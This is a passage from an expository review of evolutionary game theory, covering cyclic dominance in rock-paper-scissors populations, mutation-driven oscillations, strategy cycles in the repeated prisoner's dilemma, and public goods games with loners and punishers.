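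Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, average this drift over all possible mixtures and get 1/(20N²). When a loss s is smaller than a win, selection raises the product by an average of β(1 − s)/(420N) under their imitation rule. The outward drift shrinks with N² and the inward push only with N, so selection is stronger in large populations. The two are equal at a critical population size of

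N = 21/(β(1 − s)).

With β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the critical population size is 420, about half the 842 for the Moran process, where selection is half as strong relative to chance. Claussen and Traulsen also drew random payoff matrices with a rock-paper-scissors pattern and found a critical size whenever the infinite population would spiral inwards.

The critical size is the population size at which an average over all mixtures, each counted equally, changes sign. A smaller population can still keep all three strategies for a while, and a larger one eventually loses some of them. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) describes how the average time to extinction grows with population size N. It grows exponentially with N if the mixture is stable, as a power of N if it is neutral, and only with the logarithm of N if it is unstable. In rock-paper-scissors, these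 are the cases where a loss is smaller than, equal to or larger than a win.

In the balanced game, *Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks* (2010) measured an average extinction time of about 0.54N² updates in well-mixed populations. That is 0.54N updates per individual, the same linear growth that Reichenbach and colleagues found. Foxall, Madani and Roemer (2022), in *Fixation time of the rock-paper-scissors model*, proved that, as simulations had suggested, the time until one strategy takes over is approximately N times a random quantity that does not depend on N. The population circles the centre many times while the product of the three strategies' frequencies, which would be constant in an infinite population, changes slowly and at random. Because the multiplier is random, fixation times vary widely from run to run even in very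 large populations.

*Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations* (2019) finds that the linear growth also holds when population size changes over time, with fixation time proportional to the average size. Takeovers are much slower when lost strategies can return, as in the simulations of dormant individuals by Chacón and colleagues. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes a similar contrast in the May–Leonard model, another standard model of three competing species. Two random versions provably lose a species in finite time, whereas a version with immigration keeps cycling, with a finite average time per cycle.

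### Which strategy survives

If the three strategies are equally strong, each has a one-third chance of being the last one left. Otherwise, the weakest usually survives in a large population.

Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, simulated populations in which A converts B at rate k_A, B converts C at rate k_B and C converts A at rate k_C. In populations above about 100, the weakest strategy, meaning the one with the lowest rate, had the best chance of surviving. That chance approached certainty as the population grew, and with 10,000 individuals the weakest strategy was already almost certain to survive.

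When k_A = 0.2, k_B = 0.3 and k_C = 0.5, the population balances at 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. A converts B slowly, so B stays common and keeps C scarce. C is the only strategy that converts A, so if C dies out first, A gradually converts the remaining B players.

Berr and colleagues show that C is the most likely to die out first by considering the outermost orbit, which passes within one individual of an edge. In a population of 10,000 with these rates, this orbit comes within one individual of losing C but stays at least about 15 individuals from losing A and about 170 from losing B. A short run of bad luck can eliminate C, but eliminating A or B takes a much longer one. These gaps grow with the population, so the probability that C dies out first approaches 1 in the limit of large populations.

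Very small populations follow a different rule. With one player of each type, the first conversion determines the winner. If A converts B, only A and C remain, and C wins. If B converts C, A wins, and if C converts A, B wins. With the same rates, A survives with probability 30%, B with 50% and C with 20%. B does best because it is least likely to take part in the first conversion. Berr and colleagues call this the law of stay-out, and it describes populations of up to about 20 reasonably well. Between 20 and 100, the results are mixed.

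*Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) points out that the law of the weakest also depends on there being exactly three strategies. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a broader rule, that the prey of the prey of the weakest is the least likely to survive. With three strategies, this is the predator of the weakest, so the law of the weakest follows. With four, the rule becomes less reliable as the products of the two pairs of opposite rates get closer to each other.

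The weakest strategy has no such advantage when mutations are rare. In this model, a newcomer that beats the residents is certain to take over, so if all mutations are equally likely, the population spends a third of its time at each strategy, as in the cycle of cooperators, defectors and jokers. The weakest has its advantage only while all three strategies are present, because it depends on B keeping C's numbers low.

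### Steady oscillation with mutation

Mutation prevents permanent loss, and in an infinite population it can also turn an outward spiral into a steady oscillation. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, lets every individual turn into each of the other two types at rate μ per unit of time. A small departure from the equal mixture then grows at rate

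(s − 1)/6 − 3μ.

When a loss lowers payoff by more than a win raises it (s > 1), selection pushes the population away from the centre, while mutation pulls it back by replenishing rare types. If the mutation rate μ is below (s − 1)/18, selection is stronger near the centre, but mutation keeps the population from reaching the edges. The population then settles into a limit cycle, a closed orbit to which it returns after a disturbance. If μ is above that value, or if s ≤ 1, the oscillations die away.

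Mobilia's example has s = 1.225, which puts the threshold for μ at 0.0125. At μ = 0.01, each strategy's share oscillates regularly around one third, with a period of about 10 time units. At μ = 0.001, the shares swing from nearly 0 to nearly 1. At μ = 0.02, the oscillations die out, except in a finite population, where they continue erratically because random births and deaths keep disturbing the mixture and each disturbance sets off another damped oscillation.

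Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, asked whether the limit cycle depends on every type mutating into every other. They found one for each pattern they examined, including patterns with a single mutation path, for example from rock to paper only. For patterns that keep the equal mixture in balance, the threshold is

μ = (s − 1)/(3 × number of mutation paths).

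Mobilia's case has six mutation paths, and the cycle stops when the mutation rate along each path reaches (s − 1)/18. With only two paths, from rock to paper and back, the threshold is (s − 1)/6. The total over all paths is therefore (s − 1)/3 in both cases. Limit cycles persist even when the mutation rate is arbitrarily close to zero and the game is arbitrarily close to balanced, though Toupo and Strogatz did not prove this for every mutation pattern. Their equations apply to mutations in adults, and mutations in offspring would enter the equations differently.

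Like mutation, the payoff shocks that Wang and colleagues studied produce such an orbit, and any nonzero amount of noise is enough when s is slightly above 1. A steady oscillation among three strategies is therefore not evidence that mutation sustains it.

### From oscillation to takeovers

Lowering the mutation rate turns the steady oscillation into a series of takeovers. Yang, Rogers and Dawes (2017) studied this transition for games with s > 1 in *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance*, using theory and simulations of up to 131,072 individuals.

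In an infinite population with a low mutation rate, the limit cycle passes close to the three corners. When nearly everyone plays rock, mutation keeps paper's share at around μ. Paper then grows exponentially and takes about ln(1/μ) time units to reach a large share. The same happens at each of the three corners, so the period is roughly 3 ln(1/μ). Cutting the mutation rate tenfold adds only about 7 time units to the period.

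With N = 100,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, a share of μ would be a thousandth of one paper player, so a finite population usually has none. The cycle continues only after a rock player mutates into paper, which takes 1/(Nμ) = 1,000 time units on average. The period is then about 3/(Nμ), or 3,000 units, compared with 55 for an infinite population. If the mutation rate is ten times lower, the cycle takes ten times longer.

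The change happens when the wait for a mutant is about as long as a takeover. Yang and colleagues show that a takeover lasts at most about 4 ln N time units, and in their simulations the two periods begin to differ where μN ln N is about 1. Wu and colleagues' threshold for pairs that do not coexist is on the same scale, although it concerns time shares rather than a cycle's period.

Near this point, random steps also slow the cycle before the takeovers become separate. A step towards the edge of the triangle delays the population because the next winner becomes rarer and takes longer to recover, while a step towards the centre speeds it up. Yang and colleagues calculate that the delays outweigh the speed-ups over a full cycle. These steps are tiny relative to the population, but they matter because the orbit passes so close to the edge that a few individuals make up most of a rare type.

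For s = 1.5 and N = 100,000, the boundaries fall at these approximate mutation rates:

| Mutation rate μ | Behaviour | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.028 | Nearly equal mixture with small, erratic oscillations | – |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.028 | Steady oscillation | About 28 at μ = 10⁻⁴ |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Succession of takeovers | About 300 at μ = 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 at 10⁻⁸ |

The middle range exists only if 1/(N ln N) is below (s − 1)/18, so a game close to balanced needs a large population to have one. With s = 1.01, the population must have more than about 300 individuals. In a smaller population, takeovers overlap or follow one another at mutation rates that would stop the oscillation in an infinite population.

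The 3/(Nμ) formula also assumes that a mutant of the winning type always takes over. This is nearly true in the model of Yang and colleagues, where the probability that a single such mutant takes over approaches 1 as N grows. In general, the wait for a successful mutant is 1/(Nμρ), where ρ is the fixation probability of a single mutant, and the period of a one-way loop is the sum of the three waits. On the link from ALLD to TFT, for example, ρ can be close to 0.01, which makes the wait about a hundred times longer than 1/(Nμ).

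Yang and colleagues expect the slowdown in any reasonable model, but their own model excludes the case where a loss lowers payoff by less than a win raises it (s < 1). In that case, a large population that contains all three strategies settles into a nearly equal mixture instead of oscillating steadily. A population with only one strategy can reach this mixture if a third strategy appears while a second is taking over, which is unlikely when mutations are rare. Once there, it stays for a time that grows exponentially with N. Mutations must therefore be exponentially rare for the arrows to describe the population's long-run behaviour, even though no two of the three strategies coexist.

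## Simulations: cycles in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma differ mainly in the strategies they allow. Some allow three, and others allow too many to list. The choice of strategies affects whether a population cycles and how often it cooperates.

### Three strategies and the cost of TFT

Imhof and colleagues found the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC in a finite population, using a model that reduces TFT's payoff to account for its complexity. They were most surprised that the long-run average can be concentrated entirely on TFT, although ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium.

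García and Traulsen simulated the same three strategies without the cost, using a population of 20, β = 1 and a 90% chance of another round. Payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, averaged per round. The population spent much of its time drifting between TFT and ALLC, with everyone cooperating. Defectors could invade once ALLC players were common enough.

The formulas for the rare-mutation limit show the effect of adding a cost to this model. In the second column, TFT's payoff is 0.1 lower per round, or 1 lower over a match of average length.

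| | No cost | Cost of 0.1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| TFT takes over ALLD | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| ALLC takes over TFT | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| TFT takes over ALLC | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| ALLD takes over ALLC | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Time share of ALLD | 24% | 48% |
| Time share of TFT | 72% | 45% |
| Time share of ALLC | 5% | 7% |

The two remaining takeovers, of TFT by ALLD and of ALLD by ALLC, each have a probability below one in a million.

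In the model of Imhof and colleagues, the population cycles in the same direction with or without a cost for playing TFT. García and Traulsen attribute the cycle to the cost, which gives ALLC an advantage over TFT. Without it, the two strategies are neutral against each other, but drift still replaces TFT with ALLC, and the population spends more of its time cooperating. The cost speeds up the cycle by about 45%, mostly by making TFT easier to replace, and doubles the time spent on defection.

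The population can spend nearly all its time playing TFT if matches are very long, because TFT's first-round loss and any fixed cost per match then have little effect on its average payoff. TFT's chance of taking over defectors shrinks as 1/√N, while ALLC can replace TFT only by drift, with probability 1/N. With β = 1, TFT's time share is 90% in a population of 100 and 99% in one of 10,000. For this calculation to hold in such a large population, mutations must be extremely rare. The cost per round must also be far below 1/(βN), or ALLC will spread through selection instead of drift.

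### Including every strategy with the same memory

García and Traulsen object mainly to the choice of strategies. Two of the three always cooperate with their own kind, so a population would cooperate two thirds of the time even if payoffs had no effect. They call it problematic to explain the evolution of cooperation with a set of strategies that favours cooperation from the start.

Their remedy is to include every strategy that uses the same information. For TFT, that means the eight three-digit strategies introduced earlier, in which 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection. The last column shows how often each strategy cooperates with copies of itself when the chance of another round is 90%.

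| Strategy | What it does | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (ALLC) | always cooperates | 100% |
| 001 (TFT) | cooperates, then copies the other player | 100% |
| 100 | defects once, then always cooperates | 90% |
| 010 | cooperates, then does the opposite of the other's last move | 53% |
| 110 | defects, then does the opposite of the other's last move | 47% |
| 011 | cooperates once, then always defects | 10% |
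| 101 | defects, then copies the other player | 0% |
| 111 (ALLD) | always defects | 0% |

The average is exactly 50% because swapping cooperation and defection leaves the set unchanged. If all mutation rates are equal, any average above 50% must come from selection.

García and Traulsen report that cooperation based on reciprocity still evolves in the full set, but that the three-strategy set modestly but noticeably overestimates it. TFT and ALLD are the two most common strategies when selection is very strong, but the others also matter when it is weaker. Strategy 011, which a modeller picking strategies by hand would probably leave out, can be about as common as ALLD. These two strategies differ in only one round per match, and ALLD earns only 0.1 more per round in any mixture of them.

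García and Traulsen don't reject small models, but they want to check them against the full set of strategies. The three-strategy cycle passes part of that check, since reciprocity and ALLD remain the main rivals, but it predicts the level of cooperation less well.

The full set of strategies depends on the rules of the match. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, matches last infinitely many rounds and players make the wrong move 1% of the time. First moves therefore have no lasting effect, so the eight strategies reduce to four: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the other player defects.

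In that model, a cooperator pays c to give the other player a benefit of 1. Adding c to every payoff avoids negative values, so two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn c each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1 + c and leaves the cooperator with 0. The population of 100 cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, sometimes passing through anti-tit-for-tat between ALLC and ALLD. Removing anti-tit-for-tat changes little.

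ALLD has a time share of 61.9%, compared with an equal share of 25%. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the number of newcomers each strategy needs to gain an advantage. One ALLC player is enough among TFT players, and one defector is enough among ALLC players. Among defectors, a lone TFT player earns only as much as the residents, so it takes two TFT players to earn more.

Mistakes also weaken TFT. Two TFT players who make occasional mistakes cooperate only half the time on average and earn (1 + c)/2, whereas an ALLC player among them earns nearly 1, so selection quickly replaces TFT with ALLC. In García and Traulsen's model, players make no mistakes, and ALLC can replace TFT only by drift. This difference largely explains why their population spends most of its time at TFT and the other population spends most of its time at ALLD, even though both follow the same cycle.

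### Win-stay, lose-shift

Baek and colleagues then let players remember their own last move as well as the other player's. A strategy now specifies a reply to each of four outcomes, so there are 16 strategies. One of them, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), repeats its last move after mutual cooperation or after defecting against a cooperator, and otherwise changes it.

WSLS recovers from mistakes. If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, that player does well and defects again, while the other does badly and switches to defection. Both then earn the low payoff for mutual defection, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

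It also exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection against ALLC, a WSLS player has no reason to stop and goes on defecting until another mistake occurs. With rare mistakes, the average payoffs per round are these:

| | against WSLS | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 1 | 1 + c/2 | c/2 |
| ALLC | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1/2 + c | 1 + c | c |

An ALLC player among WSLS players earns half of what they do, so ALLC does not replace WSLS as it replaces TFT. Defectors can still invade directly if the cost of cooperation, c, exceeds 1/2, because a lone defector earns 1/2 + c while the residents earn 1.

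For a population of 100, Baek and colleagues calculate time shares that follow this division. Equal shares for the 16 strategies would be 6.25% each.

| Cooperation | WSLS | ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| Expensive | 7.8% | 26.6% |

When cooperating lowers a player's payoff only slightly, every newcomer takes over a WSLS population with probability below 1/N. Under the chance rule, no arrow leads away from WSLS, so it is not on any loop. The population still occasionally leaves WSLS, because selection in this calculation is weak enough for a disadvantaged newcomer to take over by luck. With much stronger selection, WSLS reaches almost 100% and the cycling nearly stops.

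WSLS can resist defectors more easily than it can replace them. A lone WSLS player among defectors earns half of what they earn, because it cooperates every other round. Given the payoffs in the table, the two strategies earn the same when WSLS makes up a fraction c/(1 − c) of the population. By the one-third rule, selection in a large population favours WSLS replacing defectors only if this fraction is below 1/3, which means c < 1/4. When c is between 1/4 and 1/2, WSLS can resist defectors but can replace them only by chance or through an intermediate strategy.

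Allowing more flexible strategies does not always increase cooperation. If players can respond to the other's last move with any probability of cooperation, they can use generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. It resists defectors, and the population can stay cooperative for a long time, until drift brings in strategies so forgiving that defectors can exploit them. Among strategies that also remember their own last move, Baek and colleagues found that allowing probabilistic responses reduced cooperation when cooperating lowered a player's own payoff only slightly. Selection acts only weakly against strategies that are nearly the same as WSLS, so they can spread, and some of them recover more slowly from mistakes or are easier for ALLD to invade.

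One strategy cooperates only after the other player has exploited it. Defectors would earn more than its users do, a third more when mistakes are rare, so by the usual tests it should disappear. Yet when players remember both moves and can use any probabilities, weak selection favours it most in a middle range of costs that starts at about c = 0.45. Its success depends on which newcomers arrive, and randomly drawn newcomers are almost never exact copies of ALLD. The strategy behaves like a defector against nearly all of them, but occasionally cooperates with other players who use it.

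### How neutral newcomers open the door

A strategy that no newcomer can invade directly may still be replaced in two steps. First, a neutral newcomer, which earns the same as the residents, spreads by drift. Then a third strategy, which could not have invaded the original residents, invades the new mixture. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen argue that these indirect invasions make cycles inevitable when players can use any strategy.

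The simplest case involves TFT, ALLC and ALLD. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a 90% chance of another round and a large population, a lone defector among TFT players earns 1.3 per round while they earn 3. If a share y of the residents play ALLC, the defector earns 1.3 + 2.7y, which exceeds 3 once y is above 63%. Selection does not oppose drift towards that point, because TFT and ALLC players cooperate in every round and earn the same.

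Defection can break down in the same way. Strategy 101, which defects first and then copies the other player, always defects against ALLD and against itself, so its frequency drifts among defectors. A TFT player among pure defectors earns 0.9 per round, while they earn 1. Against strategy 101, TFT earns about 1.9 because the two take turns exploiting each other. Once about a tenth of the defectors use strategy 101, TFT earns more than they do.

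In both examples, the neutral newcomer behaves differently from the residents only in situations that the residents never create. For instance, willingness to retaliate has no effect on payoffs until someone defects, so selection neither favours nor opposes it while everyone cooperates.

The neutral strategy need not take over completely. A neutral newcomer has probability 1/k of reaching k copies before dying out, so in a population of 100 it reaches a tenth of the population about ten times as often as it takes over. In the rare-mutation limit this makes no difference, because the next newcomer always arrives after drift has ended. At higher mutation rates, a TFT player can arrive while 101 and ALLD are still mixed, and a calculation based on pairs of strategies leaves out this route.

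Indirect invasions matter more in larger populations. In the three-strategy example with 20 individuals and no cost, a defector has about a one in eight million chance of taking over a TFT population directly, while an ALLC player has a one in 20 chance of taking over by drift. The first probability falls exponentially with population size N, while the second falls only as 1/N.

Game theorists define stability in several ways. An evolutionarily stable strategy must outperform any newcomer that is rare enough. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such strategy, because some newcomer always plays exactly as the residents do. A neutrally stable strategy only has to do at least as well as any rare newcomer, and infinitely many strategies do. García and van Veelen also require a strategy to be robust against indirect invasions. If the chance of another round is high enough, no strategy meets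 this condition, because every Nash equilibrium, cooperative or not, has a path out that starts with a neutral newcomer.

Simulations with large strategy sets also produce cycles. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran a computer tournament that TFT won, later simulated the evolution of strategies that remember the last three rounds. A strategy consists of one choice for each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and six for the start of a match, so there are 2⁷⁰ strategies. In populations of 20, strategies similar to TFT evolved, but the populations also cycled between defection and reciprocity within 50 to 150 generations. Kristian Lindgren simulated players who remembered up to five rounds and in some cases made mistakes, and found cycles in runs of up to 90,000 generations.

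In David Fogel's simulations, strategies were small machines with up to eight internal states, and cooperation emerged from a population of defectors. Most of his runs lasted 200 generations and a few lasted 1,000, which García and van Veelen consider too short to show whether cooperation would collapse again.

García and van Veelen wrote algorithms that identify the successive prevalent strategies in a noisy simulation and test whether each is a Nash equilibrium. They report that the simulations match the theory, moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They infer that greater cognitive ability may have little effect on the cycling, and that the way mutations explore the possible strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

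Their result is compatible with the success of WSLS. The neutral paths rely on situations that never arise without mistakes. In the game with mistakes, every situation arises sooner or later, so being unwilling to retaliate lowers a strategy's payoff. Baek and colleagues also tested WSLS against only the 15 other strategies with the same memory. When they allowed every probability of cooperation, close relatives of WSLS could invade more easily.

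### Good, bad and ugly strategies

Chen and Fu looked for the most important links among 110 strategies from the literature. They calculated the fixation probabilities for a population of 100 with β = 0.1, in games without mistakes. They drew arrows by the reverse rule and weighted each one by the ratio of the two probabilities.

They classify a strategy by what an unconditional cooperator earns against it:

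- **Good** strategies leave the cooperator with R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. TFT and WSLS are examples.
- **Bad** strategies leave the cooperator with S, the payoff for being exploited in every round. ALLD is the obvious case.
- **Ugly** strategies leave the cooperator with something in between. One that alternates between cooperation and defection belongs here.

The classes describe only how a strategy treats an ALLC player. Anti-tit-for-tat is bad because it never cooperates with an opponent that never defects, although two anti-tit-for-tat players cooperate about half the time. A strategy's class can also depend on match length. Strategy 011 is ugly in a short match, since the ALLC player gets R once, but practically bad in a very long one.

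These definitions settle some of ALLC's arrows without any simulation. A good strategy and ALLC both earn R when they meet. If a good strategy earns a against its own kind, the ratio of the takeover chances from ALLC has the exponent β(N/2 − 1)(a − R), which is never positive, because two players with the same strategy cannot average more than R each. At best, then, a good strategy is neutral with ALLC. For a bad strategy, the exponent is

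β[(N/2)(T − S + a − R) + R − a],

which is always positive because T is greater than R and a is greater than S. So ALLC has an arrow to every bad strategy, and the only good strategies that can follow it do so by drift.

Chen and Fu compare the pattern to rock-paper-scissors because their loops of three and six strategies pass through all three classes. But the classes don't relate to one another as rock, paper and scissors do, because replacement runs both ways between good and bad. ALLD (bad) replaces ALLC (good), and TFT (good) tends to replace ALLD. Two loops through chosen members cannot show that the classes themselves cycle, and even a circular flow between the three classes would be weak evidence, as the section on net flow explained.

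Roughly 1,400 of the 5,995 pairs were neutral, many of them pairs of good strategies. Chen and Fu see these neutral links as an escape route that sustains cooperation and makes it more resilient, whereas García and van Veelen think they let defectors invade. Both can be right, because drift from ALLC to TFT protects a population against defectors, while drift from TFT to ALLC exposes it to them. The effect on cooperation depends on how the population divides its time between cooperators that retaliate and those that do not.

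Chen and Fu also studied a reduced set of 25 strategies, 3 without memory and 22 that remember one round. In the long run, the good strategies together were more common than the bad or the ugly ones. They then compared results with and without each ugly strategy, and with and without each link to or from one, to see which did most to increase the good strategies' share of time and reduce the bad ones' share. They also measured betweenness centrality, which counts how often a strategy or link lies on the shortest paths between others.

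The ugly strategy that mattered most was Win-Shift, Lose-Stay, which changes its move after a good result and repeats it after a bad one, the reverse of WSLS. An extortionate strategy, whose surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is twice its opponent's, came second. The strategy that alternates between cooperation and defection came third.

Win-Shift, Lose-Stay helps cooperation, which seems strange for a strategy that changes its move whenever things go well. A calculation with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and very long matches suggests how. Two Win-Shift, Lose-Stay players end up defecting forever. Against ALLC, a Win-Shift, Lose-Stay player alternates between exploitation and cooperation and earns 3.5 per round, more than the 3 that ALLC players earn with one another. Against TFT, it repeats a three-round sequence in which each player exploits the other once and both cooperate once, so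 both earn 7/3 per round.

The table lists the takeover chances for N = 100 and β = 0.1. They depend on the newcomer's first move against ALLD, and the table assumes that Win-Shift, Lose-Stay starts by defecting.

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.098 |
| ALLC | Win-Shift, Lose-Stay | 0.023 |
| ALLD | TFT | 0.035 |
| ALLD | Win-Shift, Lose-Stay | 0.010 |
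| Win-Shift, Lose-Stay | TFT | 0.119 |

TFT replaces Win-Shift, Lose-Stay more than three times as easily as it replaces ALLD, because a lone TFT player in a Win-Shift, Lose-Stay population earns 7/3 while the residents earn 1. An ALLC population replaced by Win-Shift, Lose-Stay therefore avoids ALLD, which is much harder to leave. In another indirect invasion, a population at ALLD can drift to Win-Shift, Lose-Stay and then move to TFT.

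In their results, Chen and Fu identify the link from ALLC to Win-Shift, Lose-Stay as the critical one for most selection strengths and measures, but in their introduction and conclusion they name the link from ALLD. Both links help in the calculation above. The link from ALLC is an arrow because its fixation probability, 0.023, is above 1/N and slightly above that of the reverse link, and the link from ALLD is neutral.

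The link from ALLC is further complicated because ALLC and Win-Shift, Lose-Stay coexist. With these payoffs they balance at half each, and the chance of going from there to a complete takeover is about exp(−βN/8), which is roughly 0.3 at β = 0.1 but only one in 270,000 at β = 1. Chen and Fu warn that takeovers between coexisting strategies can take exponentially long when selection isn't weak, and that a search for key links should allow for this.

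The ranking also depends on the list of strategies. The 110 strategies come from decades of tournaments and papers, not from a rule such as including every strategy with a given memory, so the set has the problem that García and Traulsen describe. Chen and Fu stress that the exact composition of the set is very important. Their calculation also leaves out mistakes, which would remove many of the neutral links.

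### Lasting cooperation when mutations are frequent

Nearly all these results assume rare mutations. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that with rare mutations, high levels of cooperation evolve only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a threshold, which is 2 for players who remember one round. This matches the point at which defectors can invade WSLS, c = 1/2. At intermediate mutation rates, however, cooperation reached high levels even when the benefit barely exceeded the cost and players used minimal past information.

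The study attributes this to two effects. Mutation keeps populations of defectors diverse, which makes them easier to invade, and it produces mixed communities of cooperators that resist defectors better than a homogeneous population does.

The earlier examples illustrate both effects. In a large population of defectors, selection barely favours either ALLD or strategy 101 over the other, so frequent mutation between them can keep both common. TFT can then spread once a tenth of the population plays 101. Equal mutation between TFT and ALLC pulls a cooperative population towards an even mix of the two. A defector in that mix earns 2.65 per round while the cooperators earn 3, so defectors can't invade, as they could if everyone played ALLC.

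These examples use a benefit three times the cost. If the benefit is only 1.1 times the cost, defectors can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC as soon as ALLC exceeds about 9%, even in very long matches. At such low ratios, a cooperative community must consist almost entirely of strategies that retaliate, and mutation must produce these strategies.

Mutation can also sustain the cycle instead of ending it. Toupo and colleagues found steady oscillations when mutation went in only one direction, from TFT to ALLC in one version of their model and from ALLD to ALLC in another. Both mutations add unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit. García and Traulsen found in 2012 that unequal mutation rates can also reduce cooperation. Frequent mutation therefore favours lasting cooperation only if it replenishes strategies that retaliate against defectors.

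Cooperation can last even though, as García and van Veelen proved, no strategy is stable. A population can drift from TFT to another retaliating strategy while everyone in it keeps cooperating. Cooperation collapses only if drift or selection leads to strategies that defectors can exploit, and how often that happens depends on which newcomers appear and how long the population spends with each strategy.

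## Simulations: cycles when players can opt out, punish or judge reputations

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperators protect themselves by withholding help from players who defect. This works poorly in a group, because it also hurts the other cooperators, and it fails completely if the group never meets again. Models of groups therefore rely on other protections, the simplest of which is letting players opt out.

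### The loner

In a public goods game, each participant chooses whether to pay a cost c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all participants, whether or not they paid. Suppose six people can each contribute a dollar and the pool triples. If everyone contributes, each ends up two dollars ahead. But each contributed dollar becomes three dollars split six ways, which returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so each person does better by keeping the dollar. Contributing costs the contributor more than it returns whenever r is less than the number of participants.

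Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, added a third strategy, the loner, who stays out of the game and takes a small safe payoff σ. Each game starts with n people drawn at random from the population. The loners among them decline, and the rest play. If only one person is willing to play, there is no game and that person also gets σ. The safe payoff satisfies

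0 < σ < (r − 1)c,

so a loner earns more than a member of a group of defectors, who gets nothing, but less than a member of a group of cooperators.

These payoffs create a cycle. Defectors replace cooperators because they share the pool without contributing to it. Loners replace defectors because loners earn σ, while defectors earn nothing from one another. Cooperators replace loners, although the first cooperator has no advantage because it has nobody to play with and also earns σ. When there are two cooperators and both are drawn for the same game, each earns (r − 1)c, which is more than σ, whereas two defectors would earn nothing.

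The loop therefore needs r to lie between 1 + σ/c and roughly n. Below that range, loners beat cooperators, and above it, cooperators beat defectors. With σ = c = 1 and n = 5, the range is 2 to roughly 5. *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods* (2024) also reports that only certain values of r produce rock-paper-scissors dynamics.

### Why small groups help cooperators

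When cooperators, defectors and loners are all present, whether cooperators or defectors do better depends on group size. As loners become more common, fewer of the n people drawn are willing to play. Traulsen and Hauert describe how the number of participants eventually falls below r, so that players get back more from their own contribution than they put in, and cooperators spread. The cooperators' success makes joining attractive again, so groups grow and defectors regain the advantage.

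Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, however small it is. But cooperators can earn more on average, because small groups differ widely in their make-up and cooperators are more often in groups with many cooperators. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten, where r = 5 and each cooperator contributes $1. In a group of eight cooperators and two defectors, cooperators earn $3 and defectors $4. In a group of two cooperators and eight defectors, cooperators earn nothing and defectors $1. Across both groups, cooperators average $2.40 and defectors $1.60. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

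With r = 3 and n = 5, the 2002 payoff formulas imply that cooperators earn more than defectors once loners make up more than about 46% of a large population. No share of loners is enough if r is 2 or less. When almost everyone is a loner, nearly every game has just two participants, and a contributor gets back r/2 of each unit contributed. If r is below 2, that return is less than the contribution, so defecting earns more even in a pair.

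Under the replicator equation, an infinite population with r ≤ 2 spends long periods with almost everyone a loner, interrupted by short bursts of cooperation. With r > 2, it follows closed orbits around a mixture of all three strategies. The arrows are the same in both cases, provided σ is below (r − 1)c.

On the closed orbits, every strategy's payoff averages exactly σ over time, so people keep changing strategy but do no better in the long run than if the game did not exist. This is why the 2002 title refers to the Red Queen, who has to run to stay in place. Whether the oscillations last depends on how people learn. In simulations of 5,000 individuals who always copy someone with a higher payoff, the population settles into a stable oscillation. If individuals instead switch to the best reply to the current population, the oscillations die out and all three strategies coexist.

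Hauert and colleagues also placed players on a grid, where they interacted with and copied only their neighbours. Without loners, cooperators survived only if r was above about 3.9. With loners and σ = 1, they survived whenever r was above 2, in waves of cooperators, defectors and loners that travelled across the grid. For low values of r, however, the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have earned more if everyone had opted out.

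### Adding punishers

Loners can escape defectors but do nothing to stop them. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) added a fourth strategy, the punisher, who contributes and then fines each defector in the group. The model has a population of 100 with rare mutations, groups of up to five, r = 3, and c = σ = 1. Each fine lowers the defector's payoff by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3.

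Punishers can defend a population against defectors but cannot establish themselves where everyone else defects. A lone defector in a group with four punishers gets 2.4 from the pool and pays 4 in fines, ending with −1.6, while punishers who meet no defector earn 2. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors also ends with −1.6, after contributing 1, getting back 0.6 and spending 1.2 on fines. The defectors in that group lose 0.4 each, and defectors in other groups lose nothing.

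The route out of defection therefore runs through the loners. These are the fixation probabilities that matter, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer:

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 |
| Defectors | Loner | 0.25 |
| Loners | Cooperator | 0.07 |
| Loners | Punisher | 0.07 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 |

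Punishers replace loners as easily as cooperators do because a population of loners contains no defectors to fine. Punishers therefore lose no payoff by punishing and earn the same as cooperators.

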